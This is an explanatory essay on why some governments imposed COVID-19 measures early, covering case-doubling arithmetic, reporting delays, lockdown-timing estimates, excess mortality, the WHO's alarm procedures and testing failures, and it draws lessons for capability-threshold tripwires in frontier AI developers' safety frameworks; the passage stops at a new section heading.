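# Why some governments acted early on COVID-19, and what that means for AI tripwires

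## What does it mean to act early, and what is a tripwire?

COVID-19, an infectious disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, first appeared in December 2019 as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the capital of China's Hubei province. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. No vaccine was available in those first months, so governments relied on distancing and closure measures to limit its spread, such as border controls, school and workplace closures, bans on gatherings, and stay-at-home orders. Some governments imposed these measures when they knew of only a handful of domestic cases, while others waited until hospitals were filling.

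A similar question of timing has since come up in artificial intelligence (AI). Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have published safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability. This level, called a capability threshold, is meant to work as a tripwire, which is a signal and a level, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due. The record of such promises is short, but COVID-19 left a much fuller one because more than 180 governments faced the same virus within the same few months and researchers recorded each one's actions day by day.

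Acting early means taking expensive or disruptive measures while a country has few or no known cases. A government that only prints leaflets has not acted early in this sense, because leaflets cost little and disrupt almost nothing. The definition uses known cases because no government could count actual cases in early 2020.

### Doubling times and delays

An epidemic that nothing holds back grows exponentially. Each infected person infects more than one other on average, so the more cases there are, the faster new ones arrive. The handiest measure of the speed is the doubling time, the number of days in which cases double. If there are $N_0$ cases today and the doubling time is $T$ days, then after $t$ days there are

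$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

If cases double every three days, 100 cases become 800 after nine days and 102,400 after thirty. If they double every six days, 100 cases become only 3,200 after thirty days.

In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) fitted exponential curves to European countries' daily confirmed cases before strong measures took hold. They found doubling times between 2.2 and 4.3 days, with an average just under three. Because changes in testing can distort case counts, they also looked at hospital and intensive care admissions in Italy, which doubled every two to three days. Britain's scientific advisers were meanwhile assuming a doubling time of five to six days, in line with prominent early estimates from Chinese data, and revised it only after a meeting on 20 March. Pellis and colleagues point out that at the faster pace, even doubling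 a country's hospital capacity, a huge effort, would delay the point at which hospitals fill up by only three days.

Most people badly underestimate this kind of growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, subjects who were told that cases were rising by 26% a day gave a median forecast of 15,000, when the right answer was 999,253. When almost the same growth was described as a doubling time of three days, the median forecast rose to 256,000, which was still too low by a factor of four. People also underestimate growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the case totals for five days in March 2020 that had just passed. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Ministers have modellers to do this calculation for them, so the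 experiments probably explain more about why early measures looked excessive to the public than about why cabinets hesitated.

Modellers could correct the arithmetic, but they had only old data to work with. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) cites a median of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms. Waiting for a test added to the delay. From 13 March, British authorities told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care, which took about five more days on average. Pellis and colleagues estimated the two delays together at nine days or longer in every place they examined except Singapore. With cases doubling every three days, nine days meant three doublings. When a minister read of 100 new cases, those people had been infected about nine days earlier, and some 800 people a day were now catching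 the virus, even if testing had missed nobody.

Deaths lag further behind. The three studies that Wood combined put the mean time from first symptoms to death between 17.8 and 20.2 days, while a meta-analysis, *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19*, pooled a slightly different set of studies and got 15.9. With the incubation period added, a death points to an infection three weeks old or more. *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths* (Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) estimated how large an unnoticed outbreak is likely to be on the day of its first death. If 2% of cases are fatal, one death implies around fifty people who fell ill at about the same time as the person who died, roughly fifteen days earlier. Those fifty have been infecting others ever since. The median estimate was 276 cases on the day of the death if each case infects two more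 people, and 964 if each infects three. The three-day doubling seen in Europe would lie between these two scenarios. The 95% interval around the 276 runs from 5 to 5,694, so one death is a poor gauge of an outbreak's size, but it is decent evidence that tracing every contact has become very hard.

Delay is a separate problem from undercounting, although the two usually came together. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections*, estimate that unreported infections in March 2020 were probably at least ten times the reported cases. If tests catch a steady tenth of infections, reported cases still double as fast as infections do. A change in who gets tested distorts that doubling time, and Wood stresses that in the first weeks testing rules changed about as fast as the epidemic did.

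The same delay hides the effect of a government's measures. Pellis and colleagues found that in both Britain and Italy, cases kept rising at the earlier rate for about nine days after the first nationwide measure. The delay is longer for the sickest patients. In the model in *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, critical infections peak about thirty days after a 70% effective measure begins. So a government that takes a mild step and waits to see whether it works before taking a stronger one may face eight times as many daily cases by the time it finds out. This is the main reason early action has to come while the published numbers still look small.

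### How researchers record what governments did

Most comparisons of timing rest on one source, the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. Its volunteers, eventually more than 1,500, read government websites and news reports and coded the policies of 185 countries and territories for every day from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022. They scored school closing, for example, from 0 (schools open much as before the pandemic) to 3 (no pupils at any level attending in person). Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies*, explain that the coders date a policy from the day it takes effect, not the day it is announced.

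Researchers most often quote the stringency index, a number from 0 to 100 that averages nine scores. Eight cover schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, stay-at-home orders, movement within the country and international travel, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. Each score is the policy's level as a percentage of the highest possible level, after subtracting half a point if the policy applies only to part of the country. A nationwide school policy at level 2 of 3 scores 66.67. A full ban on public events, level 2 of 2, scores 75 if it applies in only one region. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample day with scores of 66.67, 0, 75, 37.5, 0, 16.67, 50, 75 and 75, for an index of 43.98.

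The index has limitations that matter for questions of timing. It leaves out testing and contact tracing, which enter a different Oxford index. It also doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. Britain and France got the same code for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, though only the French had to submit a form to leave the house. A strict rule in one province scores nearly as high as a national one. A nationwide information campaign alone raises the index to 11, so a score above zero may mean very little. The coding also requires judgement. In a check that drew mostly on regional data, two volunteers who coded the same entry independently agreed 66.54% of the time. Readers can safely interpret a gap of a few weeks between two countries, but usually not one of two days or three points.

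### Two ways to date a response

Even with perfect records, "earlier" can refer to calendar time, which is the date, or epidemic time, which is the number of days since a country's first or hundredth case. The two measures can rank the same pair of countries in opposite orders, as in this invented example, where cases double every three days in both countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
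| Hundredth confirmed case | 1 March | 18 March |
| Schools close | 10 March | 16 March |
| Closure in epidemic time | 9 days after the hundredth case | 2 days before it |
| Confirmed cases at closure | 800 | about 60 |

Country A closed its schools six days before Country B by the calendar, but Country B closed its schools eleven days earlier in epidemic time, with less than a tenth as many known cases. Similarly, Pellis and colleagues report that Italy began its national lockdown on 9 March with 7,375 confirmed cases, while India began its lockdown on 24 March with 434.

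Calendar time suits questions about decisions. News from Wuhan, and later from northern Italy, was available everywhere at about the same moment, so the date shows which governments acted on it first. Epidemic time is usually better for questions about deaths, because it is closer to how far the virus had already spread when the measures began. But a country that tests little is slow to find its hundredth case, which makes its response look prompt. Epidemic time also favors places that the virus reached late, because their governments had extra weeks to watch what happened elsewhere. Hale and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that, measured from the hundredth case, many countries in Europe and East Asia, the regions the virus hit first, were slower than average to adopt strict measures.

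Whether a country appears to have acted early can depend on how speed is measured. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing*, sorted 148 countries by the date on which their stringency index first rose above zero. The six that moved before 13 January, including Singapore and Japan, took a mean of 48.1 days from their first case to reach a high index (above 80). The 23 that moved only after 11 March took a mean of 13.2 days. Singapore and Japan both kept the index at a low or moderate level for a long time, but the index doesn't count finding cases and tracing their contacts, so the longer interval doesn't show that they were slow to respond. The countries that moved last, mostly in East and West Africa, began when much of the world was already shutting down.

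Hale and colleagues found in 2021 that most governments jumped to a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March 2020, usually before their tenth death and in many cases before their tenth confirmed case. Although the dates were close together, these governments were at different stages of their own outbreaks. The few governments that had already imposed costly measures before those two weeks are the most relevant to early action.

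### The four parts of a tripwire

A government that decides in the middle of an outbreak has to weigh old data, a curve that most people misread, and the immediate hardship its response would cause. One remedy is to decide beforehand by setting a tripwire. A complete tripwire has four parts: a signal that somebody monitors, a threshold for that signal, a response that is due when the signal reaches the threshold, and a person or body obliged to carry out the response. A hypothetical pandemic tripwire would require a regional health authority to close schools within two days once the region's hospitals admit ten patients in a week who have the virus and no link to travel. Holden Karnofsky gives an example for AI in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: if a model could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of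 mass destruction, its developer may deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

A tripwire that lacks any of these parts is weaker. The WHO's emergency declaration of January 2020, for instance, was a signal that left each government to pick its own response. The level tends to be the hardest part to write. "Ten patients in a week" is a simple count, but "a substantial chance" needs a test to give it meaning. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal test would have determined amateurs try to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that test. Testers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it.

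The trigger also has to be set well below the level at which the harm occurs. Suppose a country's hospitals can admit 800 patients a day, admissions double every three days, and a lockdown takes nine days to slow them. Admissions will double three times before the lockdown takes effect, so the trigger can be no higher than 100 a day, an eighth of capacity. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment proposes the same kind of margin for AI, called a buffer, so that the response is due when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present.

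That margin makes the two fields worth comparing. In each, someone, for example a health minister or the head of a company, has to decide when to act against a fast-growing risk on incomplete evidence. The downsides of acting are visible and immediate, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never come. Waiting would improve the evidence, but the risk grows in the meantime.

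## Did acting early save lives?

The basic case for early action is that infections grow exponentially. If they double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by $2^{7/3}$, or about five. Britain's epidemic probably grew a little more slowly. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the public inquiry into the country's response, that the doubling time in mid-March 2020 was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by between 3.2 and 3.7.

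Now suppose a government takes exactly the same measures a week sooner, and people respond to them in exactly the same way. The epidemic then starts to shrink from a much lower peak. If the doubling time is $T$ days, total infections in that wave fall by the share

$$1 - 2^{-7/T}.$$

That comes to 80% for a doubling time of three days and roughly 70% for Ferguson's range. Deaths fall by about the same share if the virus kills the same proportion of the people it infects. The arithmetic is not controversial, but critics dispute whether people would have responded the same way a week earlier, and whether a smaller first wave means fewer deaths overall.

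### Estimates of a week's delay

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used cases confirmed by English hospitals and public health laboratories. These cases at first grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day. The factor fell to 1.06 after the government advised people to limit social contact, and to 0.96 after the lockdown, so cases were then shrinking. They estimated that if both drops had come a week earlier, there would have been 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June 2020, which matches the formula's result for the initial growth rate. Assuming a fixed ratio of deaths to confirmed cases, they estimated that this would have saved about 34,000 lives. They also estimated that England would have needed 35 days of full lockdown, instead of 69, to bring daily cases down to the same level.

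The best-known British estimate comes from a more elaborate model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The paper simulates hospitals, care homes and the wider community in each of England's seven health service regions, and fits the simulation to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. It estimates that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. The estimated reduction depends a good deal on the details of the model. It was 47% in this version, but 57% in an earlier one, Imperial College London's *Report 41*, where deaths fell from 36,700 to 15,700.

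The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on the later version in its November 2025 report on political decision-making. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that ministers should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020. The report's executive summary said modelling had "established" this reduction, which it gave as 48%. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, that this wording overstated the certainty. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for advice on about 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March, and a lockdown on 16 March with no earlier advice would presumably have saved fewer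 people. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite, but he stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

Models of other countries produce effects of a similar size. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman modelled the United States county by county, using reported cases and data on people's movements. Arnold and colleagues cite their estimates that measures one week earlier would have averted 54% of reported deaths by 3 May 2020, and measures two weeks earlier 89%. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, cautioned that the model treats all distancing measures as one and applies mainly to dense metropolitan areas. In a model of Germany described in *Transmission dynamics model and the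 coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, starting distancing five days earlier or later changes total cases at least threefold, which is about what you would expect if cases double every three days.

All of these are simulations, and comparisons of real countries provide only a rough check on them. Ma and colleagues compared 148 countries, counting days from each country's first reported case. For each day sooner that a country's stringency index rose above 80, its daily cases peaked 0.65 days sooner on average. They did not measure deaths, and an early peak can still be a high one. Part of the link may also be an artefact of counting from the first case. Most governments tightened their rules in the same two weeks of March, so a country that found its first case in January tends to have a long interval both to strict rules and to its peak. Ma and colleagues adjusted for region and for when the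 response began, but this removes only some of the problem. Their data also stop on 1 May 2020, when cases were still rising in South America, southern Asia and most of Africa.

*Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave* (Ginzburg, Barasche-Berdah and colleagues, 2023) dated ten measures in 50 countries, counting from each country's hundredth case. It found that the earlier a measure began, the fewer COVID-19 deaths per million the country had recorded 60 days afterwards. This agrees with the models. But the study controlled only for whether a country was in Asia, Europe or elsewhere, so governments that acted early may also have done better for other reasons, such as good contact tracing.

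### Excess deaths over the whole pandemic

A small first wave is worth much less if the deaths simply come later. The best available test of whether they did is excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier trends. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality* (2026) explains that these include unconfirmed COVID-19 deaths and indirect deaths from the disruption. Excess deaths therefore count some of the harm that the measures did.

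*Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculated excess deaths for 34 countries, using trends from 2015 to 2019 by age and sex. The table gives its figures per 100,000 people. Negative numbers mean fewer people died than expected.

| | 2020 | 2020–2022 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −45 | −21 | −35 |
| Denmark | −21 | 26 | −21 |
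| Norway | −9 | 82 | 152 |
| Australia | −16 | 81 | 158 |
| Sweden | 73 | 131 | 169 |
| Finland | 6 | 167 | 259 |
| England and Wales | 119 | 268 | 366 |
| United States | 141 | 405 | 431 |
| Italy | 174 | 443 | 529 |

New Zealand and Australia, which both closed their borders early, did far better than Italy, England and Wales, or the United States. The gap in deaths between New Zealand and England and Wales over the five years was about one person in every 250. Plank (2025) used a different method and found a similar result for New Zealand. It estimated that deaths in 2020–2023 were 0.7% above expectation (interval −0.8% to 2.0%), so there may have been no excess deaths.

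Taiwan and South Korea are not among the 34 countries. A team at Taipei Medical University put Taiwan's average excess mortality in 2020–2023 at 3.3%, which the Taipei Times (2024) reported as similar to South Korea's and much lower than Britain's or America's. The studies' methods differ too much to rank Taiwan against New Zealand, but both countries clearly had relatively low excess mortality.

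Early action postponed some deaths rather than preventing them. Australia had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, then an excess of 81 per 100,000 people in 2022 alone. *Mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (Burnet Institute, 2025) attributes the later deaths to the highly transmissible Omicron variant and the easing of restrictions. By then Australians had vaccines, which Italians did not have in March 2020. Australia's total stayed well below those of the countries that acted late.

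If the people who died in the late-acting countries had been about to die anyway, death rates there should have dropped below the old trend once the pandemic eased. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in only three countries, Greece, Latvia and Poland, where it offset between 10% and 21% of the earlier excess mortality. Britain, Italy and the United States had no such drop in the study's main analysis.

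Some countries in central and eastern Europe locked down early and still had high death totals. Poland locked down on 13 March 2020, and Czechia and Lithuania on 16 March, at least a week before England. By the end of 2024, their excess deaths per 100,000 were 413, 578 and 1,028 respectively, all higher than in England and Wales. The worst year in all three was 2021. Locking down early in the first wave gave these countries time, but it could not protect them from later waves. Knock and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own estimate, noting that an earlier English lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

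### Did governments change behaviour, or did people act first?

According to the GB News article *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson attacked the 23,000 figure as speculative modelling presented as historical fact. Their complaint has some merit. Knock and colleagues let the rate of transmission change direction at the dates of important policies, so their estimates of those policies' effects include the effects of whatever else changed at about the same time. Arnold and colleagues improved on this by estimating the turning points from the data, but they still had to assume that both would have come a week sooner if the government had acted a week sooner.

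That assumption is weaker if people were already staying at home. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where legal restrictions differed. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points in spring 2020, and they attributed only 7 of those points to legal restrictions, so most people seem to have been responding to the danger itself.

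England's case figures suggest that people cut their contacts sharply before ministers asked them to, and that the lockdown then turned slower growth into decline. Growth in confirmed cases first slowed between 20 and 23 March. If a case took about nine days to show up in the figures, the infections behind that slowdown date from roughly 11 to 14 March, before the government advised everybody to limit contact. Cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April, which by the same reckoning reflects infections from 25 to 29 March, just after the lockdown began. Wood's reconstruction from deaths suggests the lockdown mattered less, because it puts the start of the decline in fatal infections before 24 March.

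A fall in contacts saves the same number of lives whether law or fear keeps people at home, so the benefit of acting earlier depends mainly on how much of that fall a government could have brought forward. If Britons were reacting mainly to pictures from Italian hospitals, an announcement on 9 March would have changed their behaviour less than it does in the models. The estimates for England are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but half of the smallest estimate would still be more than 10,000 lives saved.

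A review by Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled studies of spring 2020 and concluded that the average lockdown cut COVID-19 deaths by about 3% compared with mild measures, which in practice meant advice and a few restrictions. The Inquiry's 48% is instead the estimated effect of introducing the whole sequence of measures, advice included, when far fewer people had the virus. An article in the British magazine UnHerd (2025) compared the 48% with a meta-analysis result of just over 3% and called the larger figure "simply not credible". But both figures could be roughly right if most of the reduction in deaths came from mild measures and governments introduced them late.

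The same article cites more direct evidence on timing, a study in *Health Economics* which found that countries that adopted lockdown policies earlier did not have lower excess deaths. This conflicts with the result of Ginzburg and colleagues, and neither result can be dismissed. Governments tend to order lockdowns when they expect deaths to rise, which makes lockdowns look useless or even harmful in comparisons of this kind. Because the *Health Economics* result is about lockdowns, it is weaker evidence about border controls, testing or bans on large events.

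### Sweden and the islands

Sweden never ordered a national lockdown and kept its primary schools open, yet its excess deaths for 2020–2024 were less than half those of England and Wales. They were lower than Finland's and only slightly higher than Norway's. This is strong evidence that a country could avoid a disastrous death toll without a lockdown.

Sweden's record is weaker evidence against acting early. In 2020, before vaccines could have made much difference, Sweden had 73 excess deaths per 100,000 people and Finland had 6, while Denmark and Norway had fewer deaths than expected. Norway and Finland lost much or all of that advantage in 2022 and 2023, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish. The comparison is also not between lockdown and no lockdown, because none of the four countries had a nationwide lockdown in the first wave by Ginzburg and colleagues' definitions. Denmark,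 Norway and Finland closed schools and restaurants. Sweden did not, though it banned mass events and limited gatherings.

Geography is a more serious problem for generalising from the best performers. New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. The Burnet Institute accepts that isolation gave Australia a distinct advantage, but adds that Japan and Taiwan also built on lessons from earlier health emergencies, including the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus. Britain is also an island but gained little from it. The sea makes a border easier to close, but only a government that closes it before the virus is widespread gets the full benefit. A country like Italy, with busy land borders and an outbreak that began unnoticed, could not have matched New Zealand's result just by moving as fast.

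### Timing and severity

In a simulation, a modeller can vary the date of a measure and its strictness separately. In the model of Knock and colleagues, starting England's lockdown a week earlier saves about 23,000 lives in the first wave, while keeping it two weeks longer saves about 8,300 by 2 December. *Lessons from SARS-CoV-2 in India* estimates that, in the country's 2021 wave, moderate measures short of a lockdown would have prevented 91% of reported deaths if begun in February, at the first sign of rising cases, while a moderate lockdown from 19 March would have prevented 95%. The intervals are very wide (42% to 100% for the earlier measures), but on these estimates starting a month earlier roughly made up for much milder rules. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly thought that earlier restrictions might have made Britain's lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

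But a country that can sustain strict measures for only a few weeks may waste them by starting when it has ten cases, because almost everybody will still be susceptible when the measures end. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* addresses when to start such measures, and points out that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 did leaves effectively no time to learn more before deciding.

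The effect of acting early is harder to isolate in real countries. The six governments that Ma and colleagues identified as the first to respond had a mean peak stringency of 74.6, against 84 to 87 for the groups that started later, which fits the idea that early starters can use milder rules. But six countries is a very small sample, and several of the best-known early actors also had working tests and contact-tracing teams. Their low death tolls are good evidence for acting early with those tools, but much weaker evidence that acting early would have kept deaths low in a country without them.

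## What warnings did governments have, and who could see the virus at home?

Governments that acted early in 2020 had no better official warnings than those that waited. On 5 January the WHO alerted every government to a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the warnings became clearer over the next three and a half weeks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO convened at its member states' request, reconstructed these events day by day in *COVID-19* (2021). Its main dates agree with those in the WHO's (2020) timeline of its own actions.

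| Date | Signal |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 31 December | A translated news report appears on ProMED, a website for outbreak reports; Taiwan emails the WHO; Wuhan publishes a bulletin on 27 cases |
| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public; Chinese media report the first death |
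| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China; the WHO publishes a test protocol |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's Emergency Committee meets and splits; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

News of the outbreak left Wuhan within a day. The notices of 30 December leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. ProMED carried a machine translation, which the WHO's scanning software picked up. According to the Independent Panel, Taiwan's email asked for more information after Taiwanese officials saw media reports of the outbreak, though people sometimes describe it as a private warning. Taiwan seems to have quickly noticed public news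 that other governments could have noticed too.

Laboratories needed the virus's genome to design a test. Chinese scientists had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January, but it did not become public until 11 January. From 13 January, any country with a good molecular laboratory could follow a published test protocol.

The messages about human-to-human spread were less clear. On 14 January the WHO said at a press briefing that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", but it also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. The Independent Panel thinks the WHO could have told governments to assume such spread until shown otherwise, given what was already known about respiratory infections. The doubt ended on 20 January. Three days later, with 830 cases reported, China locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. Such a drastic measure was a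 strong signal to anyone watching that the illness was serious.

### How the WHO's alarm worked

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement that countries revised in 2005 after SARS. Under them, the affected country decides whether it must notify the WHO of an event, and the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

Annex 2 of the regulations covers the first decision. National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. They must always notify the WHO of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events of possible international concern, including those with an unknown cause, they answer four questions:

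1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the full text, which breaks each question into more specific ones. A yes to any of these counts as a yes to the main question. For example, an unknown agent makes an event unusual, and requests for information from foreign officials count towards the fourth question. The cause of the Wuhan cluster was unknown, and several foreign health authorities were asking the WHO about it on 31 December. On a literal reading, the cluster met the test that day, before anyone had established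 that the disease could spread between people.

For the second decision, the director-general has to judge, without any such scoring, whether an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through international spread, and may need a coordinated response. He first hears from the affected country and normally from a committee of outside experts. On 22 January 2020 the committee's 15 members could not reach a conclusion on the limited information they had, and on 23 January they split evenly. According to the WHO's timeline, several members thought they knew too little to support an alarm that was "restrictive and binary", with no intermediate level of warning.

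An all-or-nothing alarm doesn't show how worried committee members are. A member who found the outbreak worrying but unproven had to give the same answer as one who saw little danger. An even split also had the same formal result as a unanimous no, although half the committee thought the world was facing an emergency. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee changed its advice on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases and no deaths, and four of them had evidence of spread between people. News of the outbreak had taken a day to reach the WHO, and the formal alarm came 30 days after that.

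Even then, the recommendations that came with the emergency declaration were non-binding. The committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted distancing, but it did not recommend travel restrictions. Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response.

The Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month." It concluded that governments waited because most did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less disruptive than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Many moved only after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations. The word itself deserves little credit, because by then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries and many governments could see the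 danger in their own hospitals.

### The 2024 reform

The WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*). The South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, explains that they do not bind the United States because it formally rejected them.

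The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes. Annex 2 now explicitly mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. If a country refuses the WHO's help in assessing an event, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough, where the old text said only that it "may". The director-general must also decide whether any emergency he declares is a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher tier. This is a communicable disease that meets all of the following conditions:

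- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new tier sits above the old alarm and there is still no level below it, so a committee with the doubts some members had in January 2020 would again face a yes-or-no decision on the first alarm. The higher tier is more relevant to what went wrong in February, because it gives the WHO a formal way to say that an emergency threatens everybody. The risk is that governments will come to treat an ordinary emergency as mild.

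The WHO has already had to choose between the tiers. On 17 May 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but judged that it was not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only ten confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones at that point. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported. Tedros treated the missing information as part of the reason to act, although some experts had treated missing information as a reason to wait in January 2020.

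At a briefing three days later, Tedros said he was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The amendments barely altered the paragraph he relied on, so his willingness to use his powers probably explains the speed better than the reform does. The declaration did not stop the outbreak, and by 24 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). This shows how little a prompt alarm can achieve by itself, though the outbreak is a poor test of early warning because fighting in the region has hampered the response and there was no approved vaccine when it began.

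### Looking for the virus at home

A government can learn from a foreign outbreak report that a threat exists, but it needs tests to find out whether the virus is already spreading at home.

At first, countries mostly tested people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. This was a sensible way to ration scarce tests. Suppose one in 50 sick travellers from Wuhan has the virus, but only one in 10,000 other people with a cough. A hundred tests of travellers will find about two cases, while a hundred tests of the others will almost certainly find none. But a country that tests only travellers can't detect local spread, because its results will look the same whether there are no local infections or ten thousand. The Independent Panel points out that this partly explains the reassuring figures from late January, when most known cases outside China had a history of travel there.

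To detect local spread, somebody has to test sick people who have no known link to the outbreak. If a share $p$ of them have the virus, the chance that $n$ accurate tests find at least one case is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one infection, the number of tests $n$ has to be about $3/p$, where $p$ is the share of sick people who are infected. If one in 1,000 sick people is infected, it takes about 3,000 tests. A larger programme also finds a growing epidemic sooner. Testing ten times as many people each day brings the expected first detection forward by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doubling times. If cases double every three days, that is about ten days, during which infections grow tenfold.

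The United States was badly placed to detect the virus at home in February 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), its national public health agency, designed its own test and sent kits to state and local laboratories early in the month. At many of these laboratories, one component gave a positive signal even when a sample contained no virus, so they could not use the kits as supplied and had to send samples to the CDC. Hospital and university laboratories could have made their own tests, but they first needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the medical regulator, which relaxed this rule only at the end of February. South Korea, by contrast, had approved a commercial test early that month.

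The CDC's testing criteria were also narrow. For most of February, the agency largely limited testing to people with symptoms who had been to China or in contact with a known case. In California, doctors waited days for permission to test a gravely ill patient who met neither condition. The patient turned out to be the first known American case without a traceable source. Better test kits alone would not have solved this problem, because laboratories could not detect the virus in patients whom the rules excluded from testing.

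The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from thousands of people with respiratory symptoms around Seattle to learn how influenza spreads. Its researchers wanted to test swabs for the new virus, but officials objected that their research laboratory was not certified to give patients results and that participants had not agreed to this use of their samples. In late February the researchers went ahead anyway, and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled recently. The virus's genome suggested that it had been spreading in the area unnoticed, probably for weeks. The rules exist to protect patients from unreliable results and unwanted uses of their samples, but in this case following them meant missing an outbreak.

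Italy found its outbreak in a similar way. Its government had responded to the foreign alarm by suspending flights from China at the end of January, but its testing rules still concentrated on people with a link to China. In February a previously healthy man of 38 was in hospital in Codogno, a small town in the northern region of Lombardy, with pneumonia that did not respond to treatment. He had not been to China, and the rules did not call for a test. On 20 February an anaesthetist, Annalisa Malara, had him tested anyway, and the result was positive. Further tests found more cases, and within three days the government had ordered a lockdown of eleven towns. Investigators later found that people in Lombardy had been falling ill with the virus since January.

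### How much does testing explain?

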